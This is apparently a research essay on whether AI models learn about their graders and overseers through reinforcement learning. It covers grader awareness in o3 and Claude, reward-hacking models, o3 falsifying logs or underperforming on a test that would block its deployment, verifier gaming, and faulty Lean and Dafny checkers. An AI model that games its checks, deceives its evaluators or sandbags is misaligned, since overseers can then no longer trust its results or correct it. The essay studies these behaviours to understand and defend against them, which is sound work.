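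The method did less well with the copy trained to please users. In three of the four tests, that copy appeared to favour the grader slightly over users. The researchers attribute this more to the copy than to the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and this copy had learned its new preference least well. That is plausible, and the training did move the gap in the right direction, but it means the sign of a single gap is less trustworthy than a change in the gap between two versions of a model.

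They then tested two models that they had not trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had turned gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, into reward hackers through reinforcement learning on programming tasks with automatic tests. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward hacker, and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi.

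The difference between the two models matches Redwood's earlier report that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward hacking faster and reasoned about reward more openly. The documents may also have affected Kimi less because their main parties were OpenAI's grader and OpenAI's leadership. In the promise-keeping test, Kimi's gaps were smaller than the original model's or negative. They were also very uncertain, partly because Kimi almost never used one of the three features in that test.

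The reward hackers are the best evidence that reward can create more than narrow habits. The documents never mentioned the tricks that the models had learned, and those tricks had nothing to do with comprehensions. A model that had learned only how to get past automatic tests would have had no reason to write comprehensions after reading that graders liked them. Marks and colleagues taught their model about the weaknesses of reward models before rewarding it for exploiting them. Here the reward came first, so whatever made the models ready to act on information about graders was already there when they read the documents.

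This still doesn't show that the models had learned anything about a particular grader. They got the facts from the documents, and reward seems to have made them ready to use those facts. Similarly, a student can learn to ask what will be on the exam without knowing anything about the particular examiner, because the question is useful with any examiner.

### Grader awareness inside Claude models

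Anthropic has looked for similar tendencies in its own models and published the results in system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded. Anthropic says this has only modest effects on behaviour but is a trend worth watching. According to Højmark and colleagues, who summarise the card's findings, a monitor that read the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

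Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, contains more detailed measurements. The company says the model reasoned about being graded at significant rates, and didn't always put this reasoning into words. Grader awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Among coding environments, it was more common in the groups where the grader was easier to exploit. It mostly looked like a passive expectation of being graded, but in some cases the model seemed to be acting to satisfy a grader it assumed was there.

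The link with exploitable graders has two possible explanations. The model may have learned during training where thinking about the grader leads to higher reward. Alternatively, the environments with weak graders may have looked more like tests, for instance because their files mentioned tests more often, and so prompted the model to think about graders.

Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affected what the model did. Its researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with writing for a grader, and used a technique called steering to suppress them while the model worked. Three behaviours that they thought graders encouraged became less common, and the model's reward fell. This is evidence that the awareness affected the model's behaviour, which remarks in a chain of thought can't provide.

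However, the effects were mostly superficial. They concerned habits of style and presentation, some of them unwanted, and the researchers saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour when they suppressed grader awareness. Making the training environments look more like real use also changed some of the same habits considerably, but it reduced grader awareness modestly at most. So something other than the thought of a grader, plausibly ordinary habit, must have been sustaining part of the behaviour.

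Together, the o3 and Claude findings make it less likely that grader awareness is peculiar to one company's training. But the Claude findings concern only awareness, and a model can be aware of its grader without siding with it against anyone. Unlike Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic did not set the grader's wishes against those of users.

### "Autop" and "Redwood"

A grade can't convey a name, so if a model has a name for its grader, the name must come from text it has read or words it happened to produce itself. The names o3 used are therefore a useful clue to what it learned from reward and what it learned elsewhere.

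In some of its reasoning, o3 referred to an "OpenAI autop grader". A reader asked in an online discussion how the model could have learned what that was. If "autop" were the name of a real internal program, o3 would have known something specific about its overseers. One of the researchers reran an earlier count and found that the model hardly used the term at the start of its capabilities training but used it far more by the end.

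The researcher offered two explanations. Either o3 had read about a particular grader called "autop", or it used the term loosely for many things related to running and grading tests. He leaned towards the second because the usage varied so much. For example, "autop-run" seemed to mean something like a program that runs tests. The reader found the second explanation simpler and more consistent with the transcripts. The term may derive from AutoPrompt, a method for writing prompts automatically published in 2020, but that was a guess.

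Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that early checkpoints rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator", while later ones used these words more often, and more often to mean something outside the scenario that was judging the model. Reward could produce this change without teaching the model anything new about its graders. If reasoning about graders tends to go with higher scores, training will reinforce whatever words that reasoning happens to contain, and the model can develop a private vocabulary even if no grader has ever matched it.

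A model can also learn about its grader during training by reading the grader's files. The researcher wondered whether o3 had seen grading scripts in some of its training environments. Intermediate checkpoints frequently searched for the grader's files and read them. Højmark and colleagues found such behaviour in up to a third of attempts in their tests of reward-seeking. A model that reads a grading script can learn in seconds what might otherwise take thousands of passes and fails to discover, but it learns this from an accessible file rather than from its rewards. Overseers who want to limit what grades reveal would also have to keep such files away from the model.

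"Redwood" is a stranger case, because it is a real name. The research organisation METR noted that GPT-5, another OpenAI model, sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but named other organisations, such as Redwood Research, as the evaluator. In the five alignment tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied most closely, the model they examined wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". It used the name for almost anything related to evaluation, deception or AI safety. The researchers say that the model may not have been mistaken, since it might have been using the name as a general label, as people use a brand name for every product of a kind. Even so, the name is weak evidence of who was running the test. The model had presumably learned it from human writing, as it had the general ideas of tests and examiners.

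### What the models got wrong

Even when o3 correctly recognised a test, it often misjudged what the test was for. It sometimes recognised an alignment test but concluded that following instructions would be rewarded, when the test was meant to see whether it would refuse dangerous ones. In the test where a high score would block deployment, it sometimes decided that the examiners wanted to see whether it was cunning enough to score badly. It also used "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably, or changed its mind about which it was in.

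In Log Falsification, o3 sometimes reasoned that it had been honest in a similar task before, had been penalised for it, and should therefore deceive this time. This memory was probably false, because o3's capabilities training contained no alignment environments. Models of this kind have no record of their past grades to consult, so when one describes what earned reward in the past, it may be inventing a history that fits what it is inclined to do.

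Some of this confusion is unsurprising, because the alignment tests weren't part of the training and so no reward could correct the model's guesses about them. The model may have had more accurate beliefs about the graders of its programming tasks, where it received constant feedback, but the researchers didn't measure that. In the tests they did run, the model's interest in graders seems to have grown more than its knowledge of them. As training went on, the model considered a wider range of theories in the survey test about what was rewarded, whereas a learner getting closer to the truth should have been ruling theories out.

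The best-supported belief in these experiments is that finishing the task is what counts, which is a belief about what the grader accepts. The models' ideas about the people behind the grader were much less reliable, and none of these experiments tested whether reward had taught the models anything about people in general.

Mistaken beliefs can still change behaviour. OpenAI's leadership has no policy on quotation marks, and the grader preferences that Højmark and colleagues taught their models were also made up. The late checkpoint still kept or broke its promise depending on what it had read about a grader that didn't exist.

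## Whether a learner never trained on human text would do the same

The language models in these experiments had read about tests, examiners and AI training long before they received any reward. A science-only learner would have read none of this, so it might respond to grades very differently. Two readings of the evidence lead to opposite predictions about how it would respond.

On the selection reading, reward picks out ideas a model already has. On this view, o3's idea of an examiner came from human writing, and training only made the model use it more. A science-only learner has no such idea, so grades would only give it habits that suit its grader.

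On the construction reading, any capable learner will build a model of whatever decides its reward, because doing so raises the reward. Suppose a human rater misses 10% of errors when fresh and 50% when tired, and is tired half of the time. A learner that uses only the average predicts a 30% chance that the rater will miss the next error. A learner that tracks the rater's hidden state can predict more accurately. If the rater has just missed an error, the chance that they are tired is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, and the chance that they will miss another is 43%. This learner would have the beginnings of a model of a human, though it wouldn't label the hidden state as tiredness.

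That example assumes the learner can see its earlier grades. A model trained with GRPO usually can't, so it couldn't tell whether the rater was tired at that moment. It could still learn to exploit the rater's stable weaknesses, but a habit is often enough for that, without modeling the rater. The construction reading therefore seems to require more than a capable learner, because even a partly formed model of the rater would have to increase reward.

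### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some of the best support for the selection reading comes from experiments whose rewards contained little or no information about the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

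| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Grading mathematics answers by coin toss, regardless of whether they were right, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct grades. Shao, Li and colleagues trace this to the cap that GRPO puts on how far an update can move a token's probability. If the cap is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches it at 0.12. Beyond that, a reward no longer pushes the token up, but a penalty still pushes it down. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach the cap only at 1.08, and since a probability can't exceed 1, the cap never limits its rise. Over many random grades, the model therefore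 drifts towards what it already does most often.

This model's most common habit happened to be a good one. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. After training on random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code. When the researchers removed the cap, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this habit, mostly stayed flat or got worse under meaningless rewards.

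Meaningless rewards may instead have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieve answers it had memorised, according to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Both scored zero on a newer set of problems, so the Qwen model had evidently seen much of MATH-500 before. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged it.

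It is still unclear why the model improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, lists a third explanation, in which the cap's effect is too small to matter and strong models from other families improve too. All three explanations attribute the improvement to something the model already had, so none of them requires that the grades taught it anything.

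A model can change a lot after reward without having learned the change from the reward, so some of the growth in o3's reasoning about graders may have been an existing tendency getting stronger. A matching run with random grades would show how much. But the cap, at least, favours what a model already does most, and o3 rarely identified alignment tests early in its training run. The strengthening of an already dominant habit therefore doesn't explain the rise in identifying them very well.

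A model's existing habits also affect which grader errors it finds. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and others, who built arithmetic checkers that wrongly accepted any answer with a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When it was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much the feature raised the reward and how often the model used it at the start. A science-only learner would presumably miss a loophole triggered only by a polite phrase, since it would almost never write one, but it might find one triggered by a particular way of factoring a polynomial as fast as a language model would.

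### Scoring faults found without language

Learners with no language have been exploiting their scoring for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. To evolve a program, a computer makes many slightly altered copies of it, scores each by a rule called a fitness function, and breeds from the best. In one case, researchers wanted simulated creatures that could move quickly, so they scored them on speed. The creatures became tall and rigid and gained their speed by falling over instead of walking.

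Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, his system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then copied themselves quickly outside it. When he made the test inputs random, some organisms evolved to use their faster methods only part of the time, which let some of them pass.

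Ofria's organisms were short programs that knew nothing about him, so they are a clear example of learning what a grader accepts without learning anything about the people who set it up or about people in general. If a language model did the same thing, its chain of thought would probably mention an evaluation, and readers would suspect that it knew about its overseers.

These cases also count against the strictest form of the selection reading. No organism began with a response to the test inputs, so selection must have assembled one from random changes. But selection acted on an enormous number of copies, and a small change in a short program was enough to help. No similar case shows that selection could assemble an idea of an examiner. These cases don't rule it out either, because the programs were too small to contain such an idea, while a large science-only learner would be easily big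 enough.

### How well removed knowledge stays out

If developers remove material about people, they need to know whether later training will quickly restore the knowledge. The best evidence on how durable ignorance can be comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8% to 9% of all documents. The models' general abilities didn't suffer.

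The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on text about the removed subject. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards, added after a model has learned the material, tend to fail within a few hundred steps. At 1 to 3 bits per token, 300 million tokens hold 300 to 900 million bits, more than fifty times the most that R1-Zero's grades could have carried. If knowledge of people behaved like this, a few million pass-or-fail grades would restore very little of it.

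Knowledge of overseers may be different. The biology tests asked about particular facts, such as which mutations appeared when a flu virus spread through the air between mammals. A learner can't work out such a fact without being told, but it might work out from its own attempts that a checker never reads the second page. Information about people is also much harder to filter out than virology, since nearly every document contains some trace of them.

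O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. Filtering the training text would therefore not stop a science-only learner from using a grading script or a rater's comment it came across during a task.

A more recent experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), removed material closer to the subject of graders. It filtered out most discussion of AI, including science fiction about evil machines, which affected about 9% of the main training text. The models then faced scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model instead of its developers. Models trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for those trained on filtered text. Adding documents about AI systems that behave well,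 equal to about 1% of the training text, reduced the rate to 9%. Much of this last effect survived later training meant to make the models helpful and safe.

These results support the idea that what a model has read about AI systems affects how it acts when somebody addresses it as one. I would not put much weight on the difference between 45% and 31%. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the 45% may partly reflect models choosing almost at random. The filter also left in nearly everything about people. Neither group of researchers trained its filtered models against a grader with exploitable faults, which is the step that matters most here.

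### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Knowledge could also return through data that looks harmless. In 2025, Cloud and others reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else. They then train a second model, the student, on about 10,000 of these lists, and it sometimes begins to name the cat as its favourite animal.

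If a student model can pick up a love of cats by training on numbers a teacher model wrote, then a science-only learner might pick up some of an AI judge's knowledge about people from its judgments about algebra. But Cloud and others found that the effect depended on the teacher and student having started as the same model. Their explanation is that training a student to imitate such a teacher on any data at all moves the student's parameters in the same direction that the teacher's had moved, which brings other traits along. A science-only learner trained from scratch would not have started as the same model as any of the usual judges.

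Newer results conflict on how firm this limit is. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models and varied one shared property at a time. It counted how often a student preferred an animal more strongly than every comparison student did. The comparison students were trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students |
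|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can cross between unrelated models, but it is usually much weaker. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after long training that also made the student worse at language. With larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers. Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect fragile. In their experiments, it disappeared when training could change all of a model's parameters, although Tang and colleagues found it in one small model trained this way.

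Tang and colleagues also tested a method closer to grading. The student wrote its own text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token at each position. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But when the researchers excluded animal names from the comparison, almost none of the preference passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. Much of the signal had apparently been explicit, in the teacher's slightly raised probability for words such as "bear". A pass-or-fail grade on a whole answer doesn't include these word probabilities.

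In the animal experiments, the student already had concepts of cats and bears, and training only changed how much it favoured them, which fits the selection reading. A science-only learner has no concept of an impatient reader to favour. But skills can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student from a different model family gained essentially nothing, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its comparison model. Overseers worried about this could probably prevent most of this transfer by never using a judge that shares a starting model with the learner.

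### Traces of people in scientific text

A learner trained on textbooks, papers and code would still be trained on human text, because people wrote all of it. In mathematics competitions, for example, every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes marking easy, and many competitions include the current year in a problem. In exams, "Hence" at the start of a question means that the reader should use the previous part. A learner could pick up all of this as convention, but these conventions exist because people had to write, sit or mark the exams.

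Notation, units, proofs and published results also carry traces of people. People count in tens because they have ten fingers, and they chose units such as the metre and the second to suit things they could handle and notice. Mathematicians skip steps in proofs that they think readers can supply, so the gaps show roughly what a trained mathematician finds easy. The p-values in published results cluster just below the usual threshold for statistical significance, which reflects what journals accept.

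Code probably reveals the most about human mistakes. A comment might say "temporary fix, remove before the demo" or "nobody will ever enter a negative number here". The second is a programmer's false belief about users, stated next to the fault it caused. Test files show even more directly which cases programmers check and which they forget. A learner that had read millions of these would know a great deal about how graders fail, even if its developers had removed every novel and news article from its training data.

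Developers could strip out comments, rename variables and rewrite proofs in a formal language. They could also train only on computer-generated problems, though the learner would then know less. "Science-only" therefore covers a wide range of learners, and the two readings may each be right about some of them. A model trained on ordinary code already has material about human oversights for reward to select, whereas a model trained on generated equations would have to build that material itself.

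### A proposed experiment

No experiment described so far compares learners trained on human text with learners never trained on it, using the same faulty graders for both. The following design is a proposal for such an experiment, and its numbers are illustrative.

The experiment would use four learners with the same architecture and amount of training data, but different random starting parameters. All four would train on the same computer-generated mathematics and programs. For the rest of its data, one would get more generated material, one scientific text written by people, one general writing from before 1930, and one modern web text. The historical learner's data would cover schoolteachers and examiners but not reward models. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, an existing model of this kind with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published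 before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists others with cut-off years as early as 1875. Before the main test, the researchers would train all four learners until they were equally good at the tasks under a sound grader, since a stronger learner can find more of a grader's mistakes.

Next, 40 people would each hurriedly write two checking programs for very different tasks, such as algebraic derivations and circuit designs. Their oversights would give the checkers their quirks. A random generator would also produce pairs of checkers. In half of these pairs, one hidden setting would determine the faults in both checkers, as if one person had written both. In the other half, the faults would be unrelated. Because of what Egashira and others found, the researchers would match all the checkers on how many wrong outputs they accept and how often an untrained learner produces those outputs.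 The learners would receive only pass or fail results.

The main measurement is whether learning one person's first checker speeds up learning that person's second:

saving = 1 − (grades needed after the same author's first checker) / (grades needed after a different author's first checker)

A learner might need 2,000 grades to exploit the second checker if a different person wrote the first one, but only 1,200, or 40% fewer, if the same person wrote both. A person who forgets about empty inputs in algebra may also forget about disconnected wires in circuits, and a learner that had represented this forgetfulness could look for the second fault after finding the first. Some of the reduction might instead come from a habit that happens to work on both checkers. To allow for this, the researchers would test how often the learner's outputs exploit the second checker before the learner receives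 any grades from it, and discard pairs of checkers where the rate is high. They would also give a copy of each learner random grades in place of the first checker's, to measure how much of any change comes from training itself.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Learners with human text show a saving on people's checkers, and the generated-data learner shows none on any | The selection reading |
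| The generated-data learner shows a saving on people's checkers and on linked random ones | The construction reading: it models whatever lies behind its grades, human or not |
| The generated-data learner shows a saving on linked random checkers only | It can find a hidden common cause, but people's oversights are too irregular for it to use without prior knowledge |
| After 30 people's checkers, the generated-data learner becomes faster with new people's checkers but not with new random ones | The construction reading, extended to people in general |
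| Any learner shows a saving on unlinked random checkers | Neither: the experiment has a flaw |

The historical learner would help separate two kinds of prior knowledge. If it did as well as the learner trained on modern text, the advantage would come from knowledge of people. If it did no better than the generated-data learner, the modern learner's advantage would more likely come from having read about software tests and AI training. The learner trained on scientific text would show how much the comments and exam conventions help.

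The experiment would take substantial but not prohibitive computing time. Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 hours on H100 processors for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, so training four learners of that size would take about 80,000 hours, not counting grading. It would be better to start with much smaller models and repeat the experiment at several sizes, because a small learner that shows no saving may be too weak to notice what its grader misses. If the saving grew with size, that would suggest a powerful science-only system would be hard to keep ignorant of its overseers.

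## Whether fully automatic checking closes the channel

If a system learns about people because people grade it, developers could replace the graders with automatic checks. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested this for several training schemes that rely on human feedback, and thought some technical results from that work might still hold if a "purely algorithmic, independent system" supplied the feedback. They also expected an AI trained in a procedurally generated world, which a program builds from rules and random numbers, to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Automatic checking blocks several ways raters reveal information about themselves, but people still write the checkers, and models readily learn what a checker fails to check.

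### Rewards from rules, simulations and logic

A program that learns chess by playing against itself gets its rewards from the rules. Checkmate counts as a win in every game, whether or not anyone is watching, and there are no raters to get tired or disagree with each other. Nobody has to choose problems either, because the program creates new positions by playing.

The rules of chess still have a human history. One rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which stops games from dragging on. A learner will take this rule into account, but it could hardly infer from the number fifty that people have limited patience. The number never changes, so the learner has nothing to compare it with.

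A physics simulator can score designs for a wing or a bridge in the same impersonal way, but it has to approximate. Suppose it updates the positions of objects a hundred times a second. An object moving at 300 metres per second then jumps three metres at a time and may pass through a one-metre wall without touching it. A learner rewarded for getting objects past walls would learn to throw them very fast. It would have learned something about the size of the time step, but if it had never heard of programmers, it could not understand why they chose that size, perhaps to save computing time.

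Proofs can have an exact checker too. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks each step by fixed logical rules. The experts who marked proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2 had to decide how much a small gap matters. The kernel accepts only complete proofs, so a learner can't pick up those experts' habits from its verdicts.

This also answers much of Garrabrant's worry about grading how a system reasons. Shah thought overseers would need a clean standard that doesn't depend on humans, and for mathematics, formal logic is about as close to one as anyone has come.

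### The choices left around a proof checker

The kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined what this guarantee doesn't cover in five widely used sets of Lean problems. People, or programs that people wrote, still have to choose the problems, translate them, run the checker and turn its results into scores.

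The first choice is which theorems to prove. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write proofs in Lean. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its developers trained it on 80 million automatically translated statements, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2025). Automatic translation saves a great deal of human labour, but the problems being translated still reflect what their authors found interesting.

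Translation adds mistakes of its own. A translator may forget a condition, drop the second half of a question, or use a symbol that means something different in Lean. With natural numbers, for example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, many of them different versions of the same problems, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, a program could prove that the statement was faulty. Some of these statements were false. Others had contradictory assumptions, such as a number that is both above 5 and below 3, which make a theorem trivially true because any conclusion follows from them.

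Developers can look for such faults automatically. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, probably because the assumptions contradict each other. The developers made their checks strict because they would rather flag a correct statement than miss an incorrect one. This human preference about mistakes would affect a learner graded by such checks even if no person looked at its work.

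Partial credit is another human choice. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification. A program earned 1 if the verifier proved it correct and 0.1 if it compiled without errors but failed verification. Everything else earned 0, including programs that altered the specification.

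GRPO can make a reward of 0.1 encourage a program as strongly as full marks would. Suppose the model writes eight programs, of which two build and none passes verification. The average reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so each program that built gets an advantage of +1.73. Both would have got the same advantage if they had passed and earned 1. If instead one program passes, three only build and four do neither, the advantages are +2.62, −0.20 and −0.51 respectively. Tan's partial credit therefore encouraged programs that build but fail verification, mainly on tasks where no program passed.

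Over the run, the average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. At that peak, between 53% and 58% of programs passed, with the lower figure applying if every failed program built and the higher if none did. Tan read the outputs for the five problems logged at each check and found that some of the successes meant little. One specification demanded so little that a program could meet it by always returning the same number. Another included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. That program gives correct results, but the task no longer tests whether the model can write the algorithm. Five problems are too few to show how common this was.

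Tan concluded that this kind of training removes the learned reward model but "moves reward design into the formal artifact". That artifact, the specification, now contains the human judgments that a rater would otherwise have made.

People also set the limits on time and length. Proof searches can run for hours, so a developer has to decide when to stop them. A correct proof that needs 61 seconds fails under a one-minute limit, and a learner could discover that limit from its rewards. In a later run, Tan allowed four attempts at each task and multiplied the reward by 0.75 for each failed attempt before the first success, so success on the fourth attempt was worth 0.42. Answers longer than 5,120 tokens lost reward. The model's answers shrank from about 220 tokens to under 130, but the length penalty can't explain that because they were never near the limit.

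The last choice concerns the checker's own code. Older versions of Lean had a fault, since fixed by developers, that let one search command report success when the kernel had not checked a complete proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a system trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this fault. They conclude that such systems will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for a claim about every loophole, but they show that a trained prover can find a fault that many careful mathematicians had missed.

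### What faulty checkers teach

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than how often it makes them. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that depend on a feature of the answer are more dangerous because a model can learn to produce that feature.

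These are also the errors that can teach a learner about its grader. If a checker always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training can reinforce that kind of answer, whereas random errors give the learner no pattern to repeat.

A learner needs no intelligence to find such a property. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic, structured commands and short programs. The faults were ordinary, such as reading the wrong part of an answer, or checking that a value is present but not what it is. One learner was a table with one adjustable number for each ready-made answer. Its only feedback was the reward, yet it learned to earn high rewards with mostly wrong answers. A second method, which kept and varied high-scoring answers, reached an average reward of 0.967 in arithmetic, although a stricter checker accepted only 15% of its answers.

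Ray also found that two tries were usually enough to discover an exploit. This is weaker evidence about the learners than it seems, because the faulty checker wrongly accepted 87% of all cases in the main tests of structured commands. If the pool of ready-made answers was similar, two random picks would include an exploit 98% of the time, which is what Ray observed. Real checkers are better than this, and their faults are harder to reach.

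A perfectly accurate checker can have the same effect if it tests the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of toy trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that explains the difference. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker tested only whether the answer gave the right direction for every train in the examples. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule.

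The researchers caught this by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Olmo3, all trained with verifiable rewards, took the shortcut, while older models trained without such rewards never did. GPT-5-mini took it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. This fits the idea that a stronger learner, or one that reasons for longer, finds more of what its grader fails to check.

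Models from different companies and years differ in many ways besides their rewards, so comparing them isn't enough to establish the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. With the ordinary checker, a gap between the reward and the score after renaming opened during training and kept growing. With a checker that renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero. So the checker caused the gap, because the first copy learned to leave out the step that its checker didn't test.

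GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list of trains in the form of a rule. The researchers suspect that pressure to conceal the shortcut caused this. It seems at least as likely that the model did this only because the task had asked for a rule.

### Which simplifications a learner absorbs

A model doesn't learn every fault in the checker used to train it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task where the true quality of every answer could be calculated. In the task, a short program decides whether an AI agent may take an action, using ten facts such as the agent's role and the tool it wants to use. The facts can combine in only 124,416 ways, so the researchers could work out exactly which facts decided every case. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions by naming those facts.

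The true score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the named facts that mattered, and recall is the share of a sufficient set of facts that the explanation names. They combine as:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose three of a case's ten facts decide it, and an explanation names eight facts, including those three. Its recall is 1, its precision is 3/8, and its score is 0.55. A checker that tests only whether the named facts are enough to settle the case gives this explanation full marks, and would always give full marks to one that names all ten facts.

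The researchers trained copies of the model with checkers degraded in different ways, while an exact checker scored every output without affecting training. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731.

| What was wrong with the checker | True score after 150 steps | Steps with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two runs) | 0.838 and 0.905 | 11 and 24 |
| Ignored needless facts (two runs) | 0.667 and 0.639 | 68 and 51 |
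| Looked only at recall | 0.692 | 75 |
| Looked only at the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 | 137 |
| Misread each fact 15% of the time (two runs) | 0.678 and 0.648 | 0 and 0 |
| Used an outdated version of the rules (two runs) | 0.875 and 0.840 | 16 and 4 |
| Used an AI judge to read the explanations | 0.865 | 26 |

As the formula suggests, the model learned to pad its explanations with more facts when it was trained with the checker that ignored needless ones. In the first run, the checker's score on held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the recall-only checker, which has a different formula but also ignores padding, had the same effect.

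The checker that scored only decisions taught the model almost nothing. The model already got nearly every decision right, so all the explanations in a group usually scored 1, and the model couldn't learn from those scores what its overseers think of explanations. Of the 150 steps, 137 produced no signal.

More surprisingly, the outdated checker did no measurable harm, although deleting a single rule can change up to 10% of decisions. GRPO compares attempts with each other, so a checker's error reaches the learner only if it changes which attempts do better than others, and this checker still ranked explanations mostly correctly. Suppose three explanations deserve 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and a checker gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Every advantage is the same as with the correct scores, so the learner couldn't detect the mistake.

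The AI judge also ranked explanations well, which is probably why it did no harm. But this was a single run, and the judge only had to identify which facts an explanation named, so the result is no reason to trust the AI judges that let padded medical answers through.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, another model and different settings. The checker that ignored needless facts lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, clearly in seven of them. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. They tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it. This checker therefore seems to lower the true score reliably, though by an uncertain amount.

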